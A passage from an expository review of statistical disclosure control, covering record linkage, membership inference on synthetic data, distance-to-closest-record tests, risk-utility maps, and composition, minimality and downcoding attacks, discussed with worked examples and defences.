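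Counting matching rows works when the released values are coarse but true, but after noise or microaggregation, a patient's exact values may not appear in the file. Distance-based record linkage instead links each original record to the closest released record. Suppose noise changes the ages 22 and 26 to 25 and 24. The 22-year-old is now closest to the 26-year-old's row, and the 26-year-old to the 22-year-old's row, so both links are wrong. Finding a person's group is easier than finding their row. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, report that choosing the microaggregated group with the nearest average found the correct group for about 70% of people in census data.

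Probabilistic record linkage weights each attribute by how strongly agreement on it suggests that two records belong to the same person, whereas a simple distance gives sex as much weight as postal code. Let m be the probability that two records of the same person agree on an attribute, and u the probability that records of two different people do. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to a pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Agreement on sex adds about 1 point if m is 0.99 and u is 0.5, while agreement on postal code adds about 9.9 points if m is 0.95 and u is 0.001. The attacker links pairs whose total score is high enough, so one wrong value need not prevent a match.

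Shlomo (2010) lists probabilistic linkage among the main ways to assess disclosure risk in survey microdata. Another is to search for "special uniques", which are records that are unique in the sample and likely to be unique in the population too.

### Attribute disclosure

As the neighbour's case showed, an attacker can learn a person's sensitive value without knowing which row is theirs. Two of Release A's four classes reveal the outcome outright, and none of Release B's do.

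| Measure | Original | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients unique on age and district | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of linking a known patient to the right row | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Classes that reveal the outcome | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Patients whose outcome is certain | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Average accuracy of guessing the outcome | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The last row assumes that the attacker guesses the more common outcome in each class. Someone who knew only the overall readmission rate would be right half the time.

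Synthetic data have no equivalence classes made up of real people, so testers use other measures. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2025) describes several. For a given synthetic record, the targeted correct attribution probability (TCAP) is the share of original records with the same quasi-identifiers that also have the same sensitive value. For a synthetic 42-year-old from district N who was readmitted, TCAP is 1, because the only original patient with that age and district was also readmitted. Other tests simulate an attacker who knows some of a person's attributes and either copies the sensitive value from the most similar synthetic record or predicts it with a model trained on the synthetic data.

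An attacker can guess a person's outcome correctly even if the release leaked nothing about that person. If older patients often return to hospital, a useful release will show this, which will also help an attacker guess the outcomes of older patients who were never in the data. To check for leakage, a tester can run the same attack on people in the release and on people whose records the holder kept out. If the attack is right for 75% of people in both groups, its guesses reflect a general pattern. If it is right for 90% of those in the release and 75% of the others, the extra 15 percentage points probably come from individual records.

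### Distance to the closest record

The most common risk measures for synthetic data are based on how close the artificial records come to real ones. For a synthetic record s, the distance to the closest record (DCR) is

DCR(s) = min dist(s, x), over all training records x

The training records here are the real records from which the generator learned. A small distance is not necessarily suspicious, because real people also resemble one another. Testers therefore keep some real records out of training as a holdout set. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the usual test:

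1. Measure the distance from each synthetic record to its closest training record.
2. Measure the distance from each holdout record to its closest training record.
3. Find the 5th percentile of each set of distances.
4. Pass the release if the synthetic figure is at least as large as the holdout figure.

Two other tests often accompany the distance to closest record (DCR). The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides a synthetic record's distance to the closest training record by its distance to the second closest, so a low value means the synthetic record is much closer to one training record than to any other. The identical match share (IMS) test counts exact copies of training records, and a release fails if it has more of them than the holdout set.

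According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely on similarity measures alone to demonstrate privacy to clients.

Because the distance test uses the 5th percentile, it can miss a small number of near-copies. A file of 1,000 synthetic rows could contain 40 near-copies of patients' records, each with the age changed by one year, and still pass. The 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance, so the 40 smallest have no effect on it. The test for identical matches would miss these rows too. Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026), in *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that a match does not prove that the generator memorised anyone, since two people can have identical values, and that the absence of matches does not prove privacy.

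Another version measures the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any holdout record. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) subtracts the share expected by chance, which is 80% if the training set contains 80% of the real records. This version is less sensitive to the realism of the data, because unrealistic records are far from both the training and holdout records. In the percentile test, unrealistic records make the release look safer, so a poor generator can pass even if a few of its records expose someone.

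### Membership inference attacks

A membership inference attack tests for leakage without assuming that it takes the form of near-copies. The attacker has one person's record and the release, and tries to work out whether the record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive in itself, as in the addiction clinic example. A successful attack is also a useful general warning sign, because a release that would look much the same with or without a person's record cannot reveal much that is specific to that person.

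The strongest attacks use shadow models, which are the attacker's own copies of the generator:

1. Collect auxiliary records that resemble the training data.
2. Draw many datasets from them and put the target record into half.
3. Run the generator on each dataset and label each output "with" or "without" the target.
4. Summarise each output, for example by counting the rows that match the target on various random sets of columns.
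5. Train a classifier to predict the label from these counts.
6. Apply the classifier to the real release.

To measure the risk, a tester repeats the last step on many releases, half of them built with the target record. The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the attack scores a random release built with the target higher than a random release built without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

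Other attacks score many people against a single release, and an average measure of their success can be misleading. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, which looks harmless because random guessing scores 0.5. Researchers therefore also report the share of members that the attack identifies (the true positive rate) when the share of non-members that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate) is very low. In this example, the true positive rate is 10% at a false positive rate of zero.

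### Releases that pass distance tests and still leak

Yao and colleagues used membership inference attacks to check the distance tests. They applied three older generators to three datasets and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine setups, with 1,000 shadow models per record. In seven setups, every synthetic dataset passed all three distance tests. The other two setups used a Bayesian network, and 12% of the synthetic datasets failed for the UK census and 0.4% for a bank's marketing records. In most setups, the attack still had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the records, and at least 0.8 for some. On the UK census, the attack worked as well on the synthetic datasets that passed as on all of them.

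Attacking only unusual records could exaggerate the problem, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one setup, the Bayesian network on the Adult data. Every release passed the distance tests. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. Chance probably doesn't explain these results, because with several hundred test releases per record it would rarely raise an AUC above 0.55.

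The most exposed record in the nine setups, for example, belonged to the only person in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN, a neural network generator, produced that value in 92% of runs when the record was in its training data and never when it was not. The AUC was 0.94. A distance test could not detect the leak, because the country is only one of many columns. The synthetic rows with this value were not the ones closest to the real person's record.

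Yao and colleagues found similar leaks in 20 releases from two diffusion models, a newer type of generator. All 20 passed the DCR test. An attack that used only the generated data identified more than 5% of members in most of the releases, and more than 10% in some, without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. With so few non-members, the attack's underlying false positive rate could still be around 1%. A greater average distance from the training data did not reliably mean less leakage either. The correlation between average distance and attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where a positive value means that releases further from the training data leaked more. With only ten releases per model, these correlations are very imprecise.

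The findings are strong evidence that a release can pass a distance test and still leak, but weaker evidence of how much large releases leak. The setup with 200 exposed records had only 1,000 training records, so each person had a relatively large influence on the generator. A typical person in a file of a million would probably be less exposed, but someone with a rare value could still be at risk.

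### Later replies and cheaper tests

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about existing measures. They added risk to releases, for example by copying a known share of the training records into them, and found that most measures rose as the risk increased. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' results because distance measures can detect copied records, but the Dutch person's record leaked without being copied. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic records made by combining real neighbouring records, also reports that attacks can succeed on releases that appear safe by distance measures.

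A better argument for simple measures is that they take less computing time. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and has no time to train hundreds of extra generators before each release.

*ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) proposes a test that runs the generator only twice. The holder makes two training sets that may share some records but also contain different people, and generates a synthetic dataset from each. The tester trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, then checks whether it can assign real records that were in only one training set to the correct set. If it can, the synthetic data contain traces of particular training records.

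They compared this test with DCR, shadow-model attacks and DOMIAS. DOMIAS divides the density of synthetic records around a person's record by the density of real reference records there. A high ratio suggests that the generator has fitted that person's record too closely.

| Test | Generator runs | Dataset–generator pairs with detected risk |
|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 3 of 33 |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 22 of 33 |
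| ReMIA | 2 | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical record | 1,200 | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, most unusual record | 1,200 | 19 of 21 |

"Detected" means a score above 0.5 in every repetition. This is a weak standard because, with four repetitions, a test that scored at random would meet it about once in 16 tries.

ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of the shadow-model attack on a typical record, but only 0.17 with those of the attack on the most unusual one. ReMIA is therefore a promising test of typical exposure that takes little compute, but a low score does not mean that the most exposed person is safe. Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data software, so independent tests would strengthen the evidence.

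Different versions of DCR can disagree. The Bayesian network passed all of Yao and colleagues' distance tests on Adult. Scassola and colleagues' version checks whether training records are closer to the synthetic data than to holdout data. On that test, the same type of generator scored 76% on Adult, well above the 50% threshold. A report that a release "passed DCR" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

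### Averages and the most exposed person

Many risk measures are averages over everyone in the file. *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (Carey, Dick and colleagues, 2023) defines risk as the probability that an attacker correctly identifies a randomly chosen user. For a generalised table and an attacker who knows everyone's quasi-identifiers, this probability is the number of equivalence classes divided by the number of people. Suppose a file of 10,000 people has 99 classes of 101 people and one class with a single person. The average risk is 100/10,000, or 1%, but the attacker can identify the person who is alone in a class with certainty.

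Averages can also hide which patients are most at risk of attribute disclosure. An attacker guesses 75% of outcomes correctly, on average, from either Release A or Release B. In Release B, 75% of the patients in every class share the same outcome. In Release A, the attacker is certain about four patients and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly for each of the other four.

The success of attacks on synthetic data also varies between people. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that attacks succeed more often against outliers and minorities. In Scassola and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between attack scores for the typical record and for the most unusual record was 0.00, so how well a generator protected a typical person did not predict how well it protected an outlier.

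Averaged results can hide differences in how exposed individuals are. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the synthetic data company Gretel, describes a scheme for grading membership attacks that averages the results of many simulations. The best grade requires precision and accuracy below 0.5. A release could earn it even if a few people were highly exposed.

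One remedy is to attack the records of the people most likely to be at risk. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025), written by the generator's developers, does this by targeting the records furthest from their neighbours. But this selection can miss vulnerable people. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records, they found many vulnerable ones outside the 100 that the same type of distance score had selected.

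### Background knowledge and composition attacks

A risk measure also depends on its assumptions about what the attacker already knows. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Alice, who knows that her neighbour Ed is in a class of five hospital patients. Two have flu, two have lung cancer and one has mumps, so the chance that Ed has lung cancer is 2/5. Alice also knows that Ed had mumps as a child and is unlikely to have it again, which raises the chance to 1/2. If she then learns that he does not have flu, she knows that he has lung cancer.

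Knowledge about one person can also reveal something about another. Charlie, who is in the same class as Ed, has a 2/5 chance of having flu. His wife Hannah, who is in another class, has the same chance. If Alice believes that Hannah could not have flu without Charlie also having it, his chance rises to 10/19, or 53%. l-diversity accounts only for knowledge that rules out a value for one person, so it does not cover this kind of inference.

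Martin and colleagues therefore measure maximum disclosure, the highest confidence an attacker could have about any person's sensitive value given any k pieces of background knowledge (a different k from that of k-anonymity). This measure doesn't hide high-risk people in an average, and the holder doesn't have to guess which facts the attacker knows, but still has to choose how many to allow for. For Release B, even one is too many, because knowing that the 31-year-old was readmitted raises the maximum disclosure from 75% to 100%.

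Another release can supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the hospital publishes Release B and later publishes the same eight records in two different age bands, 22–31 and 37–62. The new release is 3-anonymous, and both bands contain both outcomes. Release B has one readmission among the four patients aged 22 to 37, and the new release has one among the three patients aged 22 to 31. Anyone with both releases can therefore infer that the 37-year-old was not readmitted, which neither release reveals alone.

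A hospital can avoid this mistake by using compatible age bands, as *Microdata* advises, but it cannot control what other organisations publish. Ganta and colleagues call the use of several independent releases a composition attack. In their example, Alice is 28 and has visited two hospitals with the same illness. Her employer knows this and her postal code. One hospital's release is 4-anonymous and the other's is 6-anonymous. Alice matches four records in the first and six in the second, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so her employer can infer that she has it.

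Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census datasets, Adult and IPUMS. From each they drew two overlapping samples with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the samples separately, treating occupation as the sensitive attribute. At k = 5, combining the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. The attack narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for about 95% of the shared people in IPUMS.

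l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the success of the attack but did not prevent it, and they made the data much coarser. In IPUMS, the average class had 45 people at k = 10, about 450 when the researchers added l-diversity with l = 5, and nearly 1,300 when they instead added t-closeness with t = 0.4. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the person is in both releases and can find the right class in each. This is realistic for Alice's employer but not for a stranger. The releases still met their definitions, which were never meant to cover independent releases, so a proof of k-anonymity can be correct and fail to protect Alice. Ganta and colleagues prove that differential privacy does limit such attacks.

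### Realistic attackers and failed attacks

Practitioners reply that worst-case attackers are rare. Steier and colleagues write that it is arguably unrealistic to assume an attacker has data closely resembling the training records, and that in many industrial settings the attacker has only the synthetic data. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues write that attackers usually lack the access to a generator that shadow-model attacks require. Under European data protection law, identifiability also depends on which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use.

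The reply is partly convincing. Most tests also use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes an attack look more useful than it would be in a large population. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 91% of the people it flags are members. If only 1% are members, the figure falls to 9%.

Exploiting a leak may take much less computation than discovering it. Yao and colleagues needed many generator runs to measure the exposure of the Dutch person's record, but a neighbour who knew that only one person from the Netherlands could be in the data would just have to look for the country in the release. Some more general attacks also need little computation. *MIA-EPT* (2025) trains models on the synthetic data to predict each attribute from the others, then uses their errors on a person's real record to judge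 whether that record was in the training data. It identified members of several diffusion models' training data at low false positive rates without retraining a generator for each target. A data holder also has to consider future attackers, since nobody can reliably recall a file after publishing it.

A realistic simulated attack is useful evidence, but its failure shows only that this attack failed on these targets with this information. Massoli and Spagnuolo, of Italy's national statistical institute, tested their own generator with membership attacks that did little better than chance. They warn that other attacks, or attackers with other information, might succeed. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) compared many attacks across generators and datasets and found that none was always the best. Combining several attacks was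 more reliable than choosing one in advance.

A failed attack is especially hard to interpret for new kinds of data. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), earlier membership attacks had failed to exploit the links between tables in synthetic databases, such as those between customers and their transactions. This could mean that the generators protected those links or that the attacks were not yet good enough to use them.

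## Combining risk and utility in one curve or score

A data holder who has measured the utility and disclosure risk of several candidate releases still has to choose one. To help with this choice, statisticians have developed a map that plots each candidate's risk against its utility, and a score that averages risk and information loss. Both are only as reliable as the measures they use, and a different measure of utility can reverse the ranking.

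### The risk-utility map

Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, developed the R-U confidentiality map. A data holder applies a method at several strengths, calculates disclosure risk (R) and data utility (U) at each, and plots the pairs. The resulting curve shows how much utility is lost with each reduction in risk. The parameter that sets the strength could be the variance of added noise, the k of k-anonymity or the epsilon of differential privacy.

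Duncan and colleagues' first map uses an experiment in which Winkler and Kim added noise to 64,998 records from a US housing survey, then tried to re-identify 771 people with unusual combinations of attributes. Risk, R, is the share of those people they re-identified. Utility, U, is 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the variance of the noise relative to that of the data. Raising λ² from about 0.2 to 9 reduced utility from 0.81 to 0.10 but reduced risk only slightly. Duncan and colleagues conclude that raising λ² beyond 0.2 has little value on these data.

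The curve depends on the assumed attacker. In another of their examples, risk is the reciprocal of the attacker's mean squared error in estimating one person's value, and the holder will tolerate a risk of at most 5. If the attacker can find the person's row, the holder has to add noise with a variance of about 0.2 to meet this limit. Otherwise, the original values already meet it.

It also depends on the analysis that the recipient wants to run. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004), in *Database Security and Confidentiality*, consider a survey of 1,000 teachers. The manager wants an attacker's typical error about a teacher's salary to be at least $5,000, which requires a λ² of about 0.15. This noise has different effects on different users:

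- Someone estimating the average salary loses 13% of their utility, measured as the reciprocal of the mean squared error.
- Someone using salary to predict an unaltered column gets a slope that is about 13% too small on average, and more records would not correct it.
- Someone relating salary to household income loses nothing in estimating the slope, provided the holder adds noise to both columns with the same correlation as the original values.

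For the last user, the map is a vertical line, because adding noise reduces risk without reducing utility. A data holder who drew only that map would conclude that protecting the data does not reduce its utility.

The holder can sometimes move the whole curve by explaining what was done to the data. A user who knows λ² can correct the underestimated slope. In one of Duncan and colleagues' examples, with 200 records and a predictor that explains 30% of the variation, the correction roughly doubles utility at λ² = 0.15 without changing the measured risk. Data holders usually keep such details secret to avoid helping attackers, and the attacks at the end of this section show that this concern has some basis.

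### Averaging loss and risk

Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Vicenç Torra proposed a single number instead of a curve. In its usual form, the score is the plain average of information loss (IL) and disclosure risk (DR), and the lowest score wins:

Score = (IL + DR) / 2

*SDC Score* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) explains that information loss and disclosure risk were each weighted combinations of several measures, and that the score was meant to rank masking methods and their settings. According to *Assessing the information loss*, IHSN's collection of guidance for survey statisticians, the first comparison of this kind used generic loss measures and measured risk by trying to re-identify records with both distance-based and probabilistic linkage.

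For the eight patients, the winner depends on which measures of IL and DR are used. In the table below, "linkage" is the chance of linking a known patient to the right row, "certainty" is the share of patients whose outcome an attacker can infer for certain, and "majority-rule error" is the error from predicting the more common outcome in each equivalence class.

| Loss and risk measures | Original | Release A | Release B | Both columns deleted | Lowest score |
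|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss, linkage | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | A |
| Majority-rule error, linkage | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.31 | B |
| Entropy loss, certainty | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | A and B tie |

Release A keeps more detail as measured by entropy loss, but B is harder to link, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. There is no trade-off when majority-rule error is used instead, because the two releases tie on error and B is still harder to link. A hospital that wants to support only this prediction should choose B, although the first row of the table would lead it to choose A.

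The equal weights also affect the ranking. In the first row, Release B overtakes Release A if the holder gives information loss a weight below one third. An average also lets a very good result on one measure make up for an unacceptable result on the other. In the first row, the original table, which exposes every patient, gets the same score as Release B. Loss and risk have no natural exchange rate, even when both run from 0 to 1. Domingo-Ferrer and David Rebollo-Monedero make the same criticism in a paper abstract in IHSN's collection, and explore measures based on mutual information as a remedy.

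### What a point on the frontier proves

A map keeps risk and utility separate, so it needs no exchange rate between them. One release dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The releases that no other candidate dominates form the efficient frontier. In *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, Li and Li (2009) borrow this term from investment theory, in which an investor discards any portfolio that has more risk than another without a higher expected return.

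If a release is on the frontier, no tested alternative beats it on both measures. This fact is useful but weak, since all four versions of the patients' table are on the frontier for entropy loss and linkage risk. Even the original is on it, because its information loss is zero, the lowest possible.

A release can also drop off the frontier when a new candidate is added. Suppose the hospital tests a Release C with one class for each district, the split that InfoGain Mondrian would reject. C has the same linkage risk as B, one quarter, but loses 50% of the maximum entropy while B loses 75%, so C dominates B. If majority-rule error is the utility measure instead, B dominates C, because C is useless for predicting readmission.

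A release on the frontier is not necessarily safe enough or useful enough. Every release on the housing survey's map has a risk of at least 10% for the 771 unusual people, so none would be acceptable if the holder's limit were 5%. The holder has to set that limit independently of the map, as the manager of the teacher survey did when deciding that an error of $5,000 was enough. Wei and colleagues prefer to optimise privacy and information loss together so that data owners can choose according to their needs. This gives owners more options but does not determine which are adequate. Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011), in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, consider the whole approach a powerful guide to thinking about disclosure but not a sound basis for acting.

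A worst-case figure on the risk axis can hide differences between people, just as an average can. Dewri, Ray and colleagues, in *On the Comparison of Microdata Disclosure Control Algorithms*, object that two releases with the same k count as equally private even if most people are better protected in one of them. For example, eight patients could be split into four classes of two, or into one class of two and one of six. Both splits are 2-anonymous, but in the second, six of the patients have a linkage risk of one sixth instead of one half.

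### The attacker's gain and the learner's gain

In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) asked whether generalisation is worth doing. They compared it with "trivial sanitisation", which means deleting all the quasi-identifiers or all the sensitive attributes. Trivial sanitisation gives the best protection that any method of this type can offer against an attacker who knows only people's quasi-identifiers. A generalised release is riskier, so it should be more useful to be worthwhile.

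The comparison measures both risk and utility as gains in accuracy. The attacker's gain is the increase in accuracy when guessing a person's sensitive value, compared with using a trivially sanitised file. The learner's gain is the increase in a classifier's accuracy over the better of the two trivially sanitised versions.

The patients' table has only age, district and readmission, so the attacker and a majority-rule model make the same guesses, and their gains must be equal. Both gain 25 percentage points from either Release A or Release B. For this reason, Brickell and Shmatikov gave the learner some extra columns that were neither sensitive nor known to the attacker, and also tested predictions of a non-sensitive column.

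They used the Adult dataset. In one experiment the quasi-identifiers were age, sex and race, and the sensitive attribute was occupation. An attacker with the trivial release guessed 13.3% of occupations correctly. Other releases added the following to that figure:

| Release | Attacker's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original data | 10.3 |
| k = 10 | 9.6 |
| k = 1,000 | 8.9 |
| l = 5 | 9.4 |
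| l = 10 | 4.0 |
| t = 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Quasi-identifiers deleted | 0 |

Even 1,000-anonymity removed little of the attacker's advantage. When the learner tried to predict marital status, every generalised release produced a less accurate classifier than the trivial version did. In a second experiment, marital status was the sensitive attribute, and generalised releases improved the attacker's guesses much more than the learner's predictions. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even a modest gain in privacy almost completely destroys the data's usefulness for this kind of work.

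In the first experiment, a classifier trained on the original data predicted marital status with 69.5% accuracy, and one trained without occupations reached 69.3%, so even a perfect method could have gained only 0.2 points. Brickell and Shmatikov acknowledge that this small gap makes the result unsurprising. The columns in the Adult dataset share so much information that deleting a few rarely affects accuracy much. Removing age, sex and race, for example, reduced the accuracy of income predictions only from 82.8% to 82.4%.

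They also constructed a dataset on which generalisation works perfectly. Its columns come from independent coin flips, and some outcomes are the exclusive-or of a quasi-identifier and part of the sensitive attribute. Deleting a different quasi-identifier, which reveals part of the sensitive attribute, gives the attacker no information about that attribute and keeps everything the learner needs to predict the outcomes. They doubt that real data often have this structure, and leave open whether any real dataset would give a much better result than trivial sanitisation without exposing people. Their lasting contribution is to use deletion as a baseline for both risk and utility.

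### Li and Li's reply

Li and Li first object that the design makes the result predictable without an experiment. The learner already has the extra columns, which are often related to the sensitive attribute, so a few more columns add little. The attacker starts with almost nothing and can gain more from any release.

Their deeper objection is that nobody can subtract one gain from the other, even when both are in percentage points. A release is safe only if it protects every person in it, so the holder should judge privacy by the worst case. Averaging the attacker's gain understates the harm, as it does for the four patients whose outcomes Release A reveals. Utility, however, can be measured in aggregate, because many small pieces of knowledge add up and people outside the data benefit too.

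False information also affects privacy and utility differently. If noise leads an employer to believe wrongly that a patient has a disease, the patient still suffers, but a researcher who draws a false conclusion from the same noise gains nothing. Li and Li therefore measure privacy loss against the trivial release and utility loss against the original data.

They applied this approach to Adult, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. Both measures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of KL divergence. Privacy loss is the largest distance between the mix of occupations in any person's class and the mix in the whole file. Utility loss is the average error in estimating the mix of occupations in groups, such as men over 40, that make up at least 5% of the file. Deleting every quasi-identifier gave a utility loss of 0.05, while all the anonymised releases stayed below 0.04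 and many below 0.02. With k = 5,000, utility loss was 0.029 and privacy loss was 0.086, whereas fully revealing someone's occupation would give a privacy loss of 0.49 to 0.69.

These results show that generalised data can describe large groups better than trivially sanitised data. They provide less evidence about training classifiers, because Li and Li exclude classification from their utility measure. Li and Li argue that any release that limits what an attacker can infer about the sensitive attribute also limits how well a classifier can predict it. They thereby concede much of Brickell and Shmatikov's case where the recipient wants to predict that attribute.

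The comparison between privacy conditions needs similar care because Li and Li defined t-closeness, which came out best, with the same divergence they used to measure privacy loss. The parameter t therefore directly limits the quantity on the risk axis. Li and Li were also two of the three inventors of t-closeness. They warn that other measures could change the result.

### Learning about a population and leaking a record

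Li and Li illustrate the difference between individual and aggregate knowledge with two findings that give the same probability of cancer. The first is that half the people living near a small town have cancer. Insurers may use this against the residents, but investigators can also use it to look for a source of pollution. The second is that a particular person belongs to an equivalence class of two records, one of which lists cancer. An attacker can again be 50% confident that the person has cancer, but a researcher learns nothing useful.

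Cynthia Dwork's smoking example shows the difference between such cases. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the premium of a participant it knows is a smoker. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion, and the insurer would have done the same, if he had not taken part. The insurer applied a fact about smokers to him, and the study disclosed nothing from his own record.

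The test compares what an attacker can infer about a person with and without that person's record. In a class of two records, one of them from a patient with cancer, removing that patient's record lowers the apparent risk from 50% to 0%. In a town's file of 1,000 people, 500 of them with cancer, removing one patient with cancer lowers the rate only from 50% to 49.95%. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), which examines statistical agencies' publications, judges this counterfactual approach the best suited to weighing privacy against utility, at least in the near term.

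Applying the test to the table of attackers' gains changes the meaning of the result for k = 1,000. Every class in that release has at least 1,000 people, so removing one record changes the share of any occupation in a class by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the 8.9-point gain is therefore knowledge about large groups, which the attacker could have obtained without the target's participation. Brickell and Shmatikov count the gain as a privacy loss under their definition, but by Dwork's standard very little of it is a leak. A person in one of those groups may still object to the inference, but deleting that person's record would not prevent it, so the remedy has to be a limit on how others use the finding.

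This calculation keeps the classes fixed. In practice, removing or changing one record can also change which classes the algorithm forms, and an attacker can learn from that choice.

### Minimality attacks

Wong and colleagues described such an attack in 2007. Suppose a hospital has six patients, two from district N and four from district S, and two of the six have HIV. The hospital requires that at most half of the patients in any class have HIV. Its algorithm publishes the districts separately if they meet this rule, and merges them only if they do not. The hospital publishes one merged class, in which a third of the patients have HIV.

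An attacker who knows where each patient lives can work backwards:

| HIV cases in N (2 patients) | HIV cases in S (4 patients) | Do separate classes meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No |

Only the last case would have made the algorithm merge the districts. The attacker can therefore be certain that both patients from N have HIV, although the published class implies a probability of one third. A risk-utility map would plot the release at a risk of one third, because the usual measures are calculated from the published rows without accounting for why they were published in that form.

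The attack works only if the attacker knows the algorithm, the privacy rule and the quasi-identifiers of the people in the file. The algorithm must also use the sensitive column to decide how much to generalise, and stop as soon as the rule is satisfied. An algorithm that enforces only k-anonymity and never uses the sensitive column is not vulnerable to this attack, because its choice of classes cannot depend on who has HIV. Methods that use a sensitive outcome to choose the most predictive bands do not have this protection.

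Wong and colleagues' defence first forms k-anonymous classes without using the sensitive column, then changes some sensitive values in the classes that break the rule, so some published records are false. They also proposed a stricter condition that limits the confidence of an attacker who knows the algorithm. Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility*, attribute the leak to trying too hard to minimise information loss. They found that many algorithms are immune and that careful design can remove most of the effect in others.

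### Downcoding attacks

In 2022 Aloni Cohen showed that minimal generalisation can leak information even when every column is treated as a quasi-identifier and no separate sensitive column influences the classes. A downcoding attack recovers some of the detail that generalisation removed.

For example, a file might have three yes/no columns, all of them quasi-identifiers, and a 2-anonymous release in which one class has two rows, both reading "yes, no, *", where the asterisk stands for a hidden value. If both people had given the same answer in the third column, an algorithm that never hides more than it must would have published it, because the two rows would still have matched. An attacker can therefore infer that one person answered "yes" and the other "no", which recovers both original records in full. The two records are again distinct, and each may be linkable to a named person in another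 file.

Cohen's general result covers k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness algorithms that are hierarchical, meaning they replace values with broader ones from a fixed scheme, and minimal, meaning no less generalised version would satisfy the privacy condition. For every such algorithm, there are data on which a downcoding attack succeeds if the attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution the data came from. Cohen constructed the distributions for the proof, so the result does not show that attackers can recover most records in an ordinary hospital file. It does rule out a general guarantee that minimal generalisation is safe when every column counts as a quasi-identifier.

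Keeping the algorithm secret is a weak defence against either attack. Like the users who corrected their slopes, recipients need to know how the holder altered the data, and standard software makes the method easy to guess. A better defence is to fix the generalisation rule before looking at the records. If the hospital decides in advance to publish only "under 40" and "40 or over", the choice of bands reveals nothing about the patients' exact ages. The hospital must not then adjust the rule to suit the file, because the adjustment would be a new clue. Another option is a randomised procedure whose guarantee, such as differential privacy, covers the choice of output as well as the values in it.

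Both defences usually reduce utility. A rule fixed in advance will often be coarser than the file required, so another release with the same k and less information loss will dominate the resulting release on the map. A holder who considers only releases on the frontier would then reject the safer procedure.

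## What a model trained on released data can reveal

Many people who never see a release may still use a model trained on it. The measures described so far apply to tables, and a model has no equivalence classes to count. Certifying the table is arguably still enough, because if the developer uses no other data, everything the model contains about the original records must have come through the release.

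### The post-processing argument

Information theory makes this argument exact. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. According to the data processing inequality, which Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) use in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, further processing can never increase mutual information. For original records X, a release R and a model M trained only on R,

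I(X; M) ≤ I(X; R)

Mutual information is an average, so the inequality could hold even if one patient were badly exposed. But anyone who has the release and knows the training method can train an equivalent model and attack that, so every attack on the model is also possible with the release, whichever patient is the target.

Suppose a model trained on Release A outputs the readmission rate in each equivalence class. The neighbour gets 100% for a 42-year-old from district N, which she could also have read from the table. If the model instead splits the patients only at age 40, it outputs 25% for younger patients and 75% for older ones. She can't be certain from this output that the 42-year-old was readmitted, so this model reveals less than Release A.

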